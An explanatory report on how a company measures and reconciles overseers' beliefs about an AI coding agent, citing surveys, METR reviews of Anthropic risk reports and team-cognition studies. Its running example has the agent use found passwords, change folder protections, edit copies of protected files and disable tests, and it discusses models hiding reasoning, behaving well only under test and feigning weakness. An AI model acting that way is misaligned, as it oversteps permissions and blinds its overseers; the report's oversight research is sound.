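|---|---|---|
| Missing permission – request for help | Yes | No |
| Missing permission – workaround | No | Yes |
| Request for help – halt | Yes | Yes |
| Workaround – alert | Yes | Yes |
| Alert – halt | Yes | Yes |

The two overseers share three of the five links that appear in at least one of their networks, a similarity of 0.6. Two random networks of four links would share 1.6 links on average, for a similarity of roughly 0.25, so 0.6 is well above chance. But the links they don't share concern what the agent does when it lacks a permission, which is what they most need to agree on or at least discuss. Another pair who differed only over how alerts relate to requests for help could get the same score, so the company should look at which links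 differ.

A link between two concepts in a person's network doesn't show how that person thinks they are related. The monitor may link missing permissions with workarounds because the agent often uses workarounds when it lacks permissions, while the manager links them because company rules forbid such workarounds. Their networks could be identical even though their forecasts of the agent's behavior are very different.

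Card sorting is quicker. Each overseer puts descriptions of incidents into piles of similar ones, and the company counts which pairs end up together. Suppose there are six cards:

- The agent asked for access.
- It ended the task and marked the result as unverified.
- It edited a copy of a protected file.
- It changed a folder's protection.
- It used a password that it found.
- It disabled a test.

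The lead puts the first three cards in one pile and the last three in another. The monitor does the same, except that the copied file goes with the last three. Nine pairs of cards share a pile in at least one overseer's sort, and four of those share a pile in both, so the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. The score is this low even though they disagree about only one card. The piles are more useful than the score here because they show that the two overseers should talk about copied files.

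In a concept map, people draw concepts and label the arrows between them to show what each link means, for example "missing permission *causes* workaround" or "alert *prevents* workaround". Comparing two maps takes more judgement, because someone has to decide whether "leads to" and "makes more likely" are the same claim.

Some of this work can be automated. Lindley and colleagues describe XSynth, a system that Li and colleagues presented in 2026. It uses generative AI to express each person's mental model as a network of concepts and bring the networks together. Ten design teams tried it and reported a stronger sense of having a shared mental model, but this doesn't show that their models had become more similar.

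All of these methods cover only the concepts on the list. If nobody includes "the agent copies protected files", the networks can't show that the overseers think differently about it. The networks also lack a natural measure of accuracy. A researcher can compare an overseer's network with an expert's, but no test run of the agent will show whether "alert" is close to "halt".

### Questions during a paused shift

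An overseer may make a bad prediction because they have a wrong mental model or because they missed an alert. The psychologist Mica Endsley developed a method that helps to distinguish these causes, called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers occasionally stop a simulation and quiz the participant about what is going on in it. Endsley describes three levels of situation awareness: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next.

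For the coding agent, a company could replay recorded runs on a practice screen, pause at moments the monitor can't predict, and hide the display. It could then ask the monitor which run just had a password rejected, whether this stops the agent from finishing its task, and what the agent will do next. The company could check the answers against the recording.

Say the company pauses 40 times just after a server rejects the agent's password. The monitor has noticed the rejection in 30 cases and correctly predicts the agent's next step in 27 of them. In the ten cases where the monitor missed the rejection, only two predictions are right. The overall score is 29 out of 40, or about 73 percent, but it is 90 percent when the monitor noticed the rejection. The company should therefore improve the display, since teaching the monitor more about the agent would help little. If the score had been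 equally low in the 30 cases where the monitor noticed the rejection, the monitor's mental model would have been the more likely problem.

To compare overseers, the company would show each of them the same recording and pause it at the same moments. It could then see whether the lead and the monitor predict different things from the same facts. Otherwise, their predictions might differ only because they had paid attention to different things.

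The method requires a realistic simulation and time away from live work, since pausing a real shift would leave the agent unwatched. It can also change what people look for. A monitor who has answered five questions about passwords will probably watch for passwords afterwards, so a high score late in the session may reflect the earlier questions.

### Inferring beliefs from actions

A company can infer what overseers believe from what they do, without asking them. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for detecting during an operation that members of a surgical team hold different beliefs, ideally in time to prevent a mistake.

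Seo and colleagues' main example concerns protamine, a drug that restores normal blood clotting towards the end of heart surgery. The resident anaesthesiologist should give it in small doses over five to ten minutes, because a full dose at once can cause a life-threatening reaction. Its counterpart heparin, which prevents clotting, is always given as a single dose, so an inexperienced resident may assume protamine is too. The surgeon can't see the mistake, because a sterile drape separates the surgeon from the resident. In a documented case they cite, a resident gave the full dose at once even though a senior anaesthesiologist was supervising.

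The method needs three inputs:

1. A description of the task, including its possible situations, the actions open to each person, and how likely each action is to lead to each new situation.
2. The beliefs each person might hold, and how likely someone with each belief is to take each action in each situation.
3. A record of what happened and what everyone did.

It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each belief is for each person:

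P(belief | actions) ∝ P(belief) × P(action 1 | situation 1, belief) × P(action 2 | situation 2, belief) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probabilities of moving from one situation to the next drop out of the calculation because they depend on people's actions, not their beliefs. The method picks each person's most probable belief and reports a misalignment if these differ across the team.

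An overseer of the coding agent might believe either that it asks for permission or that it looks for a workaround, with even odds at the start. Suppose a monitor who expects workarounds opens the raw command log in 60 percent of runs, and one who trusts the agent does so in 20 percent. If the monitor opens it in three of four runs, the odds that the monitor expects workarounds are 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.5, or 13.5 to 1, which is a probability of 93 percent. The lead wrote no tests for workarounds for the last two versions. If a lead who trusts the agent skips such tests 90 percent of the time and one who expects workarounds skips them 30 percent of the time, the odds that the lead trusts it are 3 × 3, or 9 to 1. The result of the method would be that the monitor and the lead hold different beliefs, and the probability that this is correct is about 84 percent.

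The method reports only whether the overseers' most probable beliefs differ, so it can hide a lot of uncertainty. If the monitor were 55 percent likely to expect workarounds and the lead 55 percent likely to trust the agent, the method would report a misalignment, although the chance of one would be only 50.5 percent. A company would do better to report that probability.

Seo and colleagues tested the method on 300 computer-simulated protamine procedures in which the surgeon always expected small doses and the resident had a 50 percent chance of expecting a single dose. Residents who understood the task were more likely to communicate with the surgeon before the drug was due, which gave the method earlier evidence to use. When the surgeon asked for protamine, the method correctly detected 119 of the 155 teams with differing beliefs, or 76.8 percent.

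That figure is not enough to judge the method, because a program that raised an alarm every time would also detect all 155 mismatched teams. The method classified 66.3 percent of the 300 teams correctly, so it must also have raised about 65 false alarms among the 145 teams whose beliefs matched. Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake. But the simulated residents held the wrong belief half the time. If only one in 20 did and the error rates stayed the same, about 92 percent of the alarms would be false, and surgeons might soon ignore them.

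With a complete record of the operation, the method always identified the misalignment, because the dose showed what the resident believed. That is too late to prevent the error, but it can reveal near misses. In 31 of the simulated operations, the resident gave the full dose and the patient happened to have no reaction, so without a check the team might never have learned about the misunderstanding.

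In another simulation, a nurse had to fetch either sutures or a scalpel and might have misunderstood which one a colleague wanted. The method detected 75.9 percent of misunderstandings from the first few steps after the request and 98.5 percent from complete records.

Real overseers would be much harder to analyse. In these simulations, the researchers specified exactly how people with each belief behave and gave the method those same specifications. A company would have to estimate them, and real people also act for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about the agent. A monitor might open the command log out of boredom or because the manager asked for it. The method also assumes that nobody's belief changes during the task and that each person's actual belief is among the candidates it considers. It is better suited to narrow questions, such as whether a monitor expects workarounds, than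 to finding out everything an overseer believes about an agent.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

AI developers also ask employees what they think their models can do, and sometimes base safety decisions on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic asked them whether the model could more likely than not replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools around it. The answer mattered because such a model would need stronger safeguards, and Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out that it was one.

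Eleven people said replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Some of those last five had also given answers that were hard to reconcile with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card's summary gives the result as 0 of 16.

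The follow-up evidently uncovered some misunderstandings. People who disagree about a survey question may only have read it differently, and a short conversation can settle this. But Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied a higher risk. Suppose four of the 16 think replacement is likely, but two of them misread the question and tick "unlikely", while two people who think it unlikely tick "likely" by mistake. The raw count of four is correct only by chance. If the company then contacts only the people who ticked "likely", it will correct two answers and report a count of two.

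Anthropic used the survey in a risk report, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so it would have been more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one gave no direct answer. From summaries of the conversations, METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it thought people might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey.

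Its more serious objection was to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each put the chance at 45 percent would all have ticked it, and the result would be zero out of 16 even though they thought replacement was almost as likely as not. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 percent" or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording may have influenced people too. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs into whether the model needed the stronger safeguards, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also thought 16 people were too few. Even if they had been a random sample and all had truly said no, up to about 17 percent of staff could plausibly have disagreed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of other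 evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research.

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One said it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. This time Anthropic didn't follow up, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

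| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Replacement already possible | 2 | 1 |
| Possible within three months | 3 said likely | 4 said 50% chance |
| Total, before any follow-up | 5 (31%) | 5 (28%) |
| Total after follow-up | 0, with one answer missing | No follow-up |

Staff's first answers barely differed between the two surveys, so most of their apparent shift towards being more impressed, from the published "0 of 16" to the later 5 of 18, comes from the follow-up. A company that surveys its overseers about successive versions should publish their first answers alongside any corrections, and follow up in the same way each time.

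Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Someone can believe this and still think the model is far from replacing a junior colleague, so productivity questions don't measure beliefs about replacement. "Productivity" can also mean different things, so METR (2026) asked technical workers separate questions about speed and about the value of the work to people and their teams.

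Anthropic's later assessments don't depend on counting opinions this way. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) names the company's day-to-day use of the model as the most significant factor in judging that it can't replace researchers. It also reports results from CoBench, a test in which a model must find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. Staff could forecast a model's score before the test, and the result would show whose view of the model was most accurate.

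### Costs and side effects

| Method | Main cost | What it reveals | Does asking change the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Many runs for each case | Similarity and accuracy, in the cases tested | A little at first, and more once people see the results |
| Guesses about colleagues | More questions as the team grows | Disagreements that people don't know about | Often, because people start to compare views |
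| Networks, card sorts and maps | Rating or sorting many items, then interpreting them | How people connect ideas | Somewhat, because the list suggests what matters |
| Paused simulation | A simulator and time off shift | Whether a wrong prediction comes from a missed fact | Yes, by drawing attention to what the questions mention |
| Inference from actions | Detailed logs and a model of how beliefs affect behaviour | Beliefs during live work | No questions, but people may act differently if they know someone is watching |
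| Staff survey | Little, unless there are follow-up conversations | Opinions on broad questions that are hard to test | Possibly, through leading wording or follow-up |

Forecasts are the best place to start with the coding agent's three overseers, because the company can check them against the agent's behaviour. Each overseer can also guess their colleagues' answers without any further runs. The slower methods are useful when a forecast reveals a difference that nobody can explain. For example, a card sort might show that two overseers mean different things by "workaround", and a paused simulation might show that one of them keeps missing an alert.

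Every method that relies on questions needs careful wording, because a question can change what an overseer believes. The 2022 review gives the example that asking someone how trustworthy an AI system is may make them more sceptical. An overseer who has never thought about stolen passwords will start to do so when a form mentions them. The company can reduce this effect by first asking an open question, such as what the agent is most likely to do wrong this month, and then presenting specific cases.

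In a larger team, the company can also measure the effect of asking by giving a randomly chosen half of the monitors the question about stolen passwords, then planting the same few password cases in everyone's practice runs a week later. If the monitors who answered the question catch more of these cases, the question changed what they were looking for, and their answers no longer describe how the rest of the team works.

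## How to reconcile overseers' beliefs and keep useful dissent

Once a company knows that its overseers disagree, its next step should depend on why. If they use the word "workaround" differently, they need a better definition, which more test runs won't provide. If only one of them knows about an update, the others need to hear about it. If they all know the same facts and still expect different things, they need a way to compare forecasts without simply deferring to the most senior person.

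| Why the overseers disagree | What may help |
|---|---|
| They use a label differently | Labelling separately, discussing the differences, revising the rubric and labelling new cases |
| One of them knows something the others don't | Structured handoffs, cross-training and debriefs |
| They make different forecasts from similar information | Private forecasts, a discussion, then a second round of private forecasts |
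| They explain the same behaviour differently | An experiment whose result each of them predicts beforehand |
| They would make different decisions about a release | A written argument with signed reviews |
| Their beliefs have drifted apart over time | Shared records and checkpoints |

All of these methods can also leave people agreeing on something false.

### Revising a rubric

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of how teams of AI agents fail, such as by ignoring another agent's input or ending a task too early. Three annotators separately labeled five transcripts using a draft of the taxonomy, and their agreement was low, with an average kappa of 0.24. They then discussed the disputed cases together and redefined, split, merged, added and dropped categories until they agreed on all five transcripts.

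If they had stopped there, they would have shown only that people can agree about transcripts they have already discussed. They therefore tested the revised taxonomy on new transcripts, twice:

| Round | Taxonomy | Transcripts | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First draft | Five | 0.24 |
| 2 | Revised | Five new ones | 0.92 |
| 3 | Same as in round 2 | Five more new ones | 0.84 |

This is a large improvement, though five transcripts per round is a small test. The same three people also labelled every round, so they may have remembered from their discussions how to treat borderline cases that the written definition didn't cover. A company that wants to know whether its rubric works on its own should give it to someone who took no part in the discussions.

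Even with a good taxonomy, people agree less on fine distinctions. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators who classified failures with the taxonomy in front of them had an agreement of 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones. These are Jaccard scores, which divide the number of labels both annotators chose by the number at least one chose. They don't correct for chance, so they aren't comparable with MAST's kappas. If the company halts the coding agent after any workaround, its overseers don't need to agree fully on which kind of workaround it was.

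Suppose the three overseers disagree about runs in which the agent copies a protected file and edits the copy. They might add a rule that this counts as a workaround if the agent then uses the copy instead of the original. They could then label 50 new transcripts to see whether agreement improves. But a rule that edited copies never count would improve their agreement just as much, and all three would then clear runs that break the company's policy. Kappa can't show which rule is better, so someone has to compare the rubric with what the company is trying to prevent.

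A clear rubric can also keep an overseer from reporting something it doesn't cover. The company could let overseers mark a run as "worrying, but no label fits" and read those runs separately. These runs would help the company find new categories, and overseers wouldn't have to misuse an existing label to get attention.

### Passing on what one person knows

Hospitals have tested one way of passing on information between shifts. In 2014, Starmer and colleagues reported on I-PASS, a programme for junior doctors who hand over patients to a colleague. Its name stands for the five parts of a handoff:

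- **I**llness severity
- **P**atient summary
- **A**ction list
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans
- **S**ynthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points and asks questions

The study covered 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals, before and after they introduced the programme. The programme included training and observation of handoffs as well as the five-part structure.

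| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent, while spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals might explain the improvement. The last row makes this less likely, because unpreventable harm hardly changed, and healthier patients or less thorough record checks would probably have reduced it too. However, the reduction in errors was significant at only six of the nine hospitals, and the study can't show which part of the programme was responsible.

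A shift monitor could hand over the coding agent's runs in much the same way. The outgoing monitor would say which runs look most worrying, what the agent is doing in each, what still needs checking, and what to do if something goes wrong, such as the agent's tool for requesting help failing. The incoming monitor would then summarise this and ask questions. Reasons matter as much as facts in this handover. In a scientific team that Lindley and colleagues studied, people who passed on code written by AI agents often explained what it did but not why, which the next person needed to know to continue the work.

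A handoff passes on mistakes as easily as correct information. If the outgoing monitor wrongly thinks a run is harmless, the incoming monitor can repeat that assessment perfectly, and both will then believe it. As a safeguard, the incoming monitor could read the raw log of one or two runs before hearing the summary.

Cross-training, in which people learn something of each other's jobs, is slower but lasts longer. They may hear a description of a colleague's work, watch it, or do it themselves. In two laboratory experiments with 94 teams in total (Marks and colleagues, 2002), cross-training gave team members more similar mental models of how the team works together. Teams with more similar models coordinated better and helped each other more, which improved their performance. An evaluation lead who spends a few shifts at the monitor's desk would learn which alerts are easy to miss. But if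 everyone learns to look for the same things in the same way, the company may lose the independence that makes a second overseer useful.

Debriefs, in which people review what they did and what they could do better, have the most evidence behind them. In 2013, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled results from 46 samples with 2,136 people. On average, those who held debriefs outperformed those who didn't by 0.67 standard deviations, which means a typical person who debriefed did better than about 75 percent of the comparison group. The benefit was similar for teams and individuals, and in simulations and real work. The meta-analysis measured performance, so it doesn't show that debriefs work by making mental models more similar.

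Before discussing an incident, the overseers could each write down what they had expected the agent to do. Otherwise the first plausible explanation may become everyone's memory of events. They should also debrief after some shifts without incidents, because a workaround that everybody missed won't prompt a debrief.

None of these studies tested people who oversee AI systems. Doctors usually find out fairly soon if a patient gets worse, while overseers may never learn about a workaround they missed. The results are a good reason to try these methods, but they don't show how many more failures overseers would catch.

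### Forecasting, discussing and forecasting again

Overseers can have the same information and still make different forecasts. In the previous example, the evaluation lead, shift monitor and release manager put the chance that the agent would ask for access at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. If they met to agree on one number, it might depend mostly on who spoke first or had the most authority.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Experts answer a question privately, see the rest of the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again, often over several rounds. In an early study, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to reduce American munitions output by a given amount. The experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final ones from 167 to 360. Nobody has been able to check whether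 the final answers were right.

Other studies used questions with known answers. In a review, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of separate individuals in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with groups that held ordinary discussions, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Delphi therefore seems to help on average, though most of these experiments were small and they used the method in different ways.

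The IDEA protocol adds a real discussion. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each person investigates the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess.
2. The group sees everyone's answers and discusses the reasons for the differences.
3. Each person privately makes a second estimate.
4. A facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

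Overseers don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and check that they all understood the question the same way.

The discussion might reveal that the release manager based the 0.1 forecast on a report about an older version of the coding agent. The three forecasts might then become 0.85, 0.6 and 0.55, raising their average from 0.53 to 0.67. The manager would have a good reason for the change, which anyone could verify by checking the report's date. But the numbers could be the same if the manager had moved only because the lead sounded confident. It would therefore help to have each person write a sentence explaining any change, and to keep the first forecasts alongside the second ones.

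AI agents that debate each other face a similar danger. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, once the agents had seen each other's answers, fewer of their failures came from poor reasoning or evidence and more came from how they reached consensus. The paper recommends checking evidence and preserving disagreement before the agents settle on an answer. People may respond differently to each other's answers, but the advice is sensible for them too.

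Even long and careful discussion may not make forecasts converge. In a 2023 study, reported in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of whom were forecasters with excellent records. For eight weeks, they read background material, debated, and looked for questions that would explain their disagreement.

| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
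|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times at the end. The institute thought neither group had moved substantially towards the other. It found little sign that the gap came from misunderstandings or from different expectations about the next few years. The groups seemed to differ more in their views of the longer term and in their general outlook, such as how quickly they thought the world could change.

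It was still useful for the groups to look for events by 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best candidates was an independent evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Overseers who can't settle a forecast today could also look for events that would change their estimates.

The institute has since checked short-term forecasts from a related tournament it held in 2022. Expert forecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The two groups had agreed that it was unlikely, and both had greatly underestimated AI progress. Participants' accuracy on these short-term questions wasn't clearly related to how much long-term risk they expected, so the results couldn't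 settle who was right about catastrophe.

Overseers of a coding agent have an easier task than people forecasting the year 2100, because they can run the agent and see what it does. But their forecasts are useful mainly if someone compares them with the result. Otherwise, even a polite, well-organised discussion could lead the overseers to agree on a probability of 0.1 that the agent will ask for access, when it actually asks in 70 percent of runs.

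### Agreeing on a test

By now the lead and the monitor may make similar forecasts for the usual situation but explain them differently. The lead may think the agent asks because it was trained to be cautious, while the monitor may think it asks because it has a convenient tool for asking. More discussion may not help, since the runs they have seen fit both explanations.

Scientists with rival theories sometimes design an experiment together. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published such a test of two theories of consciousness. Supporters of both had agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted about brain activity, and laboratories with no stake in either tested 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. Leading supporters kept defending their theories, but they could no longer easily claim to have predicted whatever the experiment found.

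The lead and the monitor could agree to remove the help tool and run the agent 40 times on tasks that need a permission it lacks. The agent could still stop and report the problem in its final message. The lead predicts workarounds in 5 percent of these runs, and the monitor predicts 30 percent. They agree beforehand that six or more workarounds will favour the monitor's explanation and that five or fewer will favour the lead's.

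Forty runs are enough to tell these two predictions apart, since the test will wrongly favour the monitor only about 1.4 percent of the time if the lead's prediction is exactly right, and the lead about 0.9 percent of the time if the monitor's is. But if the true rate is 15 percent, which neither predicted, the test will favour the monitor about 57 percent of the time and the lead the rest. They should therefore report the number of workarounds as well as the winner, and might agree to do more runs if that number is close to six.

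Writing the predictions down first also matters, because people can nearly always fit a result into an explanation afterwards. The researchers who argued about OpenAI's o3 made progress when one of them named a result that would change his mind. The lead and monitor can name such results before anyone has a result to defend.

Suppose the agent tries a workaround in 11 of the 40 runs, and the lead now accepts that the agent depends heavily on the tool. A test that distinguishes between two explanations can still fail to rule out a third. The agent might recognise the exercise as a test and behave better than it would in real work. Both overseers would then agree on a workaround rate that is too low. The company could check this by comparing the result with recorded live runs in which the tool happened to fail.

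### Signed reviews of a release decision

If the release manager has to decide before every disagreement is settled, they can write down the argument for release and ask others to review and sign it. Anyone can then see who accepted the conclusion, who objected to a step in the argument, and whether the objection affected the decision.

Anthropic tried something similar in 2025 as practice for decisions about more dangerous models. Four authors wrote a report on Claude Opus 4's "sabotage risk", the risk that the model would act on its own in a misaligned way and contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The model was already in use, and company policy didn't yet require such a report. Two members of an internal team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety work wrote one review, and METR wrote another. Anthropic published the report and both reviews.

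Anthropic (2025) based the argument on three claims about the model:

1. It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

The report then examined nine ways sabotage might happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models or leaking the company's secrets. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

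In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR assessed 16 claims separately. It agreed with 14, including the overall conclusion, and "mostly" agreed with the other two, which were the second and third in the list above. METR thought Anthropic was too confident about what it could learn from the model's written reasoning and from tests:

| Question | Anthropic's authors | METR |
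|---|---|---|
| Could the model hide bad aims? | It would have to do so without any written reasoning, which was very unlikely | It might find this natural, or learn it in training |
| Could it behave well only in tests? | This would take more reliability than the model had | Recognising a test might be simple enough to need no written reasoning |
| Would it gain by seeming less capable? | Probably not, because people would then use it less | Possibly, if it was waiting for a better opportunity |
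| How hard would it be to sabotage safety research or training data? | They rated the complexity of the necessary actions | They hadn't explained how they reached the ratings |

METR considered the third of these disagreements minor and the others significant. None changed its overall conclusion, because METR also relied on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities. This is a helpful way to record dissent because readers learn both that METR objected and that it would have reached the same verdict even if all its objections were correct.

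The internal reviewers took a similar position. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the report by someone who worked on it, they checked the facts and analysed many results themselves. They disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that both reviews raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. They largely agreed with the reviews but didn't endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for a consensus.

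The reviewers also improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the final issues were new, so the revisions must have dealt with more of the original ones than the totals show.

METR's most valuable contribution was probably a question about training. It had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't penalised the model for writing about bad behaviour, such as scheming or deception, in its reasoning. Such a penalty could teach a model to leave these thoughts out, which would make its written reasoning look more innocent than it was. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and the authors revised parts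 of the report.

According to Anthropic, its internal miscommunications about this became clear only because of METR's questions. If METR had accepted the first answer, it would have agreed with Anthropic on a premise that was probably false. The signed reviews would then have made the mistake look more credible.

Three documents with the same conclusion are weaker evidence than three independent investigations. METR got much of its information from Anthropic. It wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Anthropic could also review METR's text for confidential information before publication, although METR says this didn't alter its conclusions or tone.

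The shared conclusion is also vague. The people who reached it wrote that they didn't understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. One person who agrees to "very low" might mean a chance of one in a thousand, and another might mean one in a million. Each reviewer could at least give a private range, even if the company doesn't publish a combined figure.

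METR made two recommendations that would help with any written argument for release. The first was to say which pieces of evidence are critical, meaning that a different result would change the conclusion. The second was to make more predictions about a model's performance before testing it, which would show how well people understood the model and draw attention to surprises.

METR continued to publish its disagreements in 2026. When it reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage and on automated research for Claude Opus 4.6, it published an original and an updated review of each, with an appendix on how they differed. In the sabotage review, METR (2026) mainly disagreed about whether the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR had raised the same problem in 2025, so readers could see that the two organisations still hadn't settled it, which a joint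 statement that the risk was very low would have hidden.

### Recording a dissent about the coding agent

The release manager can use the same approach for the coding agent. All three overseers now accept that the agent often tries workarounds when the help tool is unavailable, but they disagree about how often the tool will be unavailable. The manager expects it to be down in about 10 of next month's 10,000 runs. The monitor expects about 100, because the tool relies on a chat service that tends to fail at busy times. The monitor wants the company to delay the release until it can halt runs automatically when the tool fails.

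The manager decides to release the agent now, with an alert for each failure and an automatic halt to follow later. The monitor signs a short dissent:

- **Forecast:** the tool will be unavailable in at least 100 of the next 10,000 runs.
- **Reason:** the chat service failed on four busy afternoons last month.
- **What I would do instead:** delay the release until automatic halts work.
- **What would change my mind:** fewer than 30 such runs a month for three months.
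- **Manager's reply:** the alert is enough for now, but if there are more than 30 such runs in any month, we will suspend the agent until automatic halts work.

The manager can act before everyone agrees, and the monitor doesn't have to pretend to. They have also agreed on what will happen if the manager is wrong. They chose three months because failures of a chat service tend to come in clusters, so one good month would prove little.

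The lead should sign a review as well, and say what it covered. "I read the results of the 40 runs without the tool but didn't check how reliable the chat service is" is much more useful than "approved". If the lead hasn't checked the service, their signature gives the manager no reason to think the monitor is wrong about it.

If managers file written objections without replying, people will stop writing them, and a lack of objections could then mean either that everyone agrees or that everyone has given up. Once a year, the company could check which objections turned out to be right. It should also review a sample of decisions nobody objected to, since otherwise it would miss mistakes that everyone shared.

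### Keeping shared records up to date

A written record of what the overseers agreed doesn't ensure they will still agree a month later. Lindley and colleagues use the term "coordination continuity" for how well people and AI agents maintain a workable basis for acting together as their work develops. They argue that access to the same information isn't enough, because a plan or goal can stay in a shared folder long after it has stopped being a good guide to action.

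The study covered two teams and the team that ran it. The first was a team of machine-learning researchers with quarterly goals, two-week work cycles and weekly meetings. Its members said that sometimes everyone thought they were pursuing the same objective but understood the priorities or the next steps slightly differently. Often nobody noticed until the next meeting. AI agents could make this worse, because they produced more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

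The second was a small scientific team that kept its notes, data definitions and earlier work in a shared store for people and AI agents. People didn't always check the store for updates, and it didn't highlight changes. The team had more success with "question loops", in which an AI agent asks structured questions one at a time before starting a piece of work. Once, three members gave three different answers to the same question. The team discussed such differences and wrote down its decisions, but left out much of the reasoning.

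Lindley and colleagues had the same trouble themselves. They stored goals, specifications and transcripts of all their meetings where their AI agents could use them. The goals often stayed the same while the team's thinking changed, and the agents consulted the goals first, even though the newer thinking was somewhere in the 186 meeting transcripts.

Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which people build a shared basis for action, act on it, drift apart and rebuild it. Not all drift needs correcting, and they want software to preserve differences that don't interfere with the work. Drift becomes harmful when people's expectations are incompatible and one person's action depends on another's. The best time to check is at what they call a "consequential moment", when someone is about to rely on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other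 people.

For the coding agent, such moments would include a new version, wider permissions, a change to the help tool and a new overseer. Each time, the company could ask the three overseers a few questions about what they now expect, and have them answer privately before they talk. The scientific team usually worked through its questions together around one screen, which helps discussion but makes it easy to go along with the first answer.

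Each entry in the shared record should show which version of the agent it describes, who accepted or opposed the entry, and whether anything has replaced it. It should also include a brief reason, as in "Alerts cover only the project's own files because the agent can't edit anything else." From that reason, a new monitor can see that the entry will no longer be safe to rely on if the agent becomes able to edit other files.

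The evidence for this approach is still limited. Lindley and colleagues relied on small qualitative studies, including one of their own team, and used AI to help analyse them. They haven't tested whether checkpoints reduce harmful drift. They cite an evaluation of the XSynth program, but it showed only that design teams felt more strongly that they shared a mental model. The machine-learning researchers had also felt they shared one, even though they were interpreting the same objective differently. In a better evaluation, people would make private predictions before and after using the program, and evaluators would compare these with each other and with what happened.

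Checkpoints also take time, and overseers who have to confirm the same beliefs every week will soon do it without thinking. It is better to ask only when the answer could change what someone does. Suppose the company replaces the chat service two months after the release. The monitor's dissent was about the old service, so the record should mark it as out of date, and the monitor should say whether the objection still stands. If the manager instead added two quiet months with the old service to one with the new service, the dissent would expire even though no one had tested whether the new service stays up on a busy afternoon.
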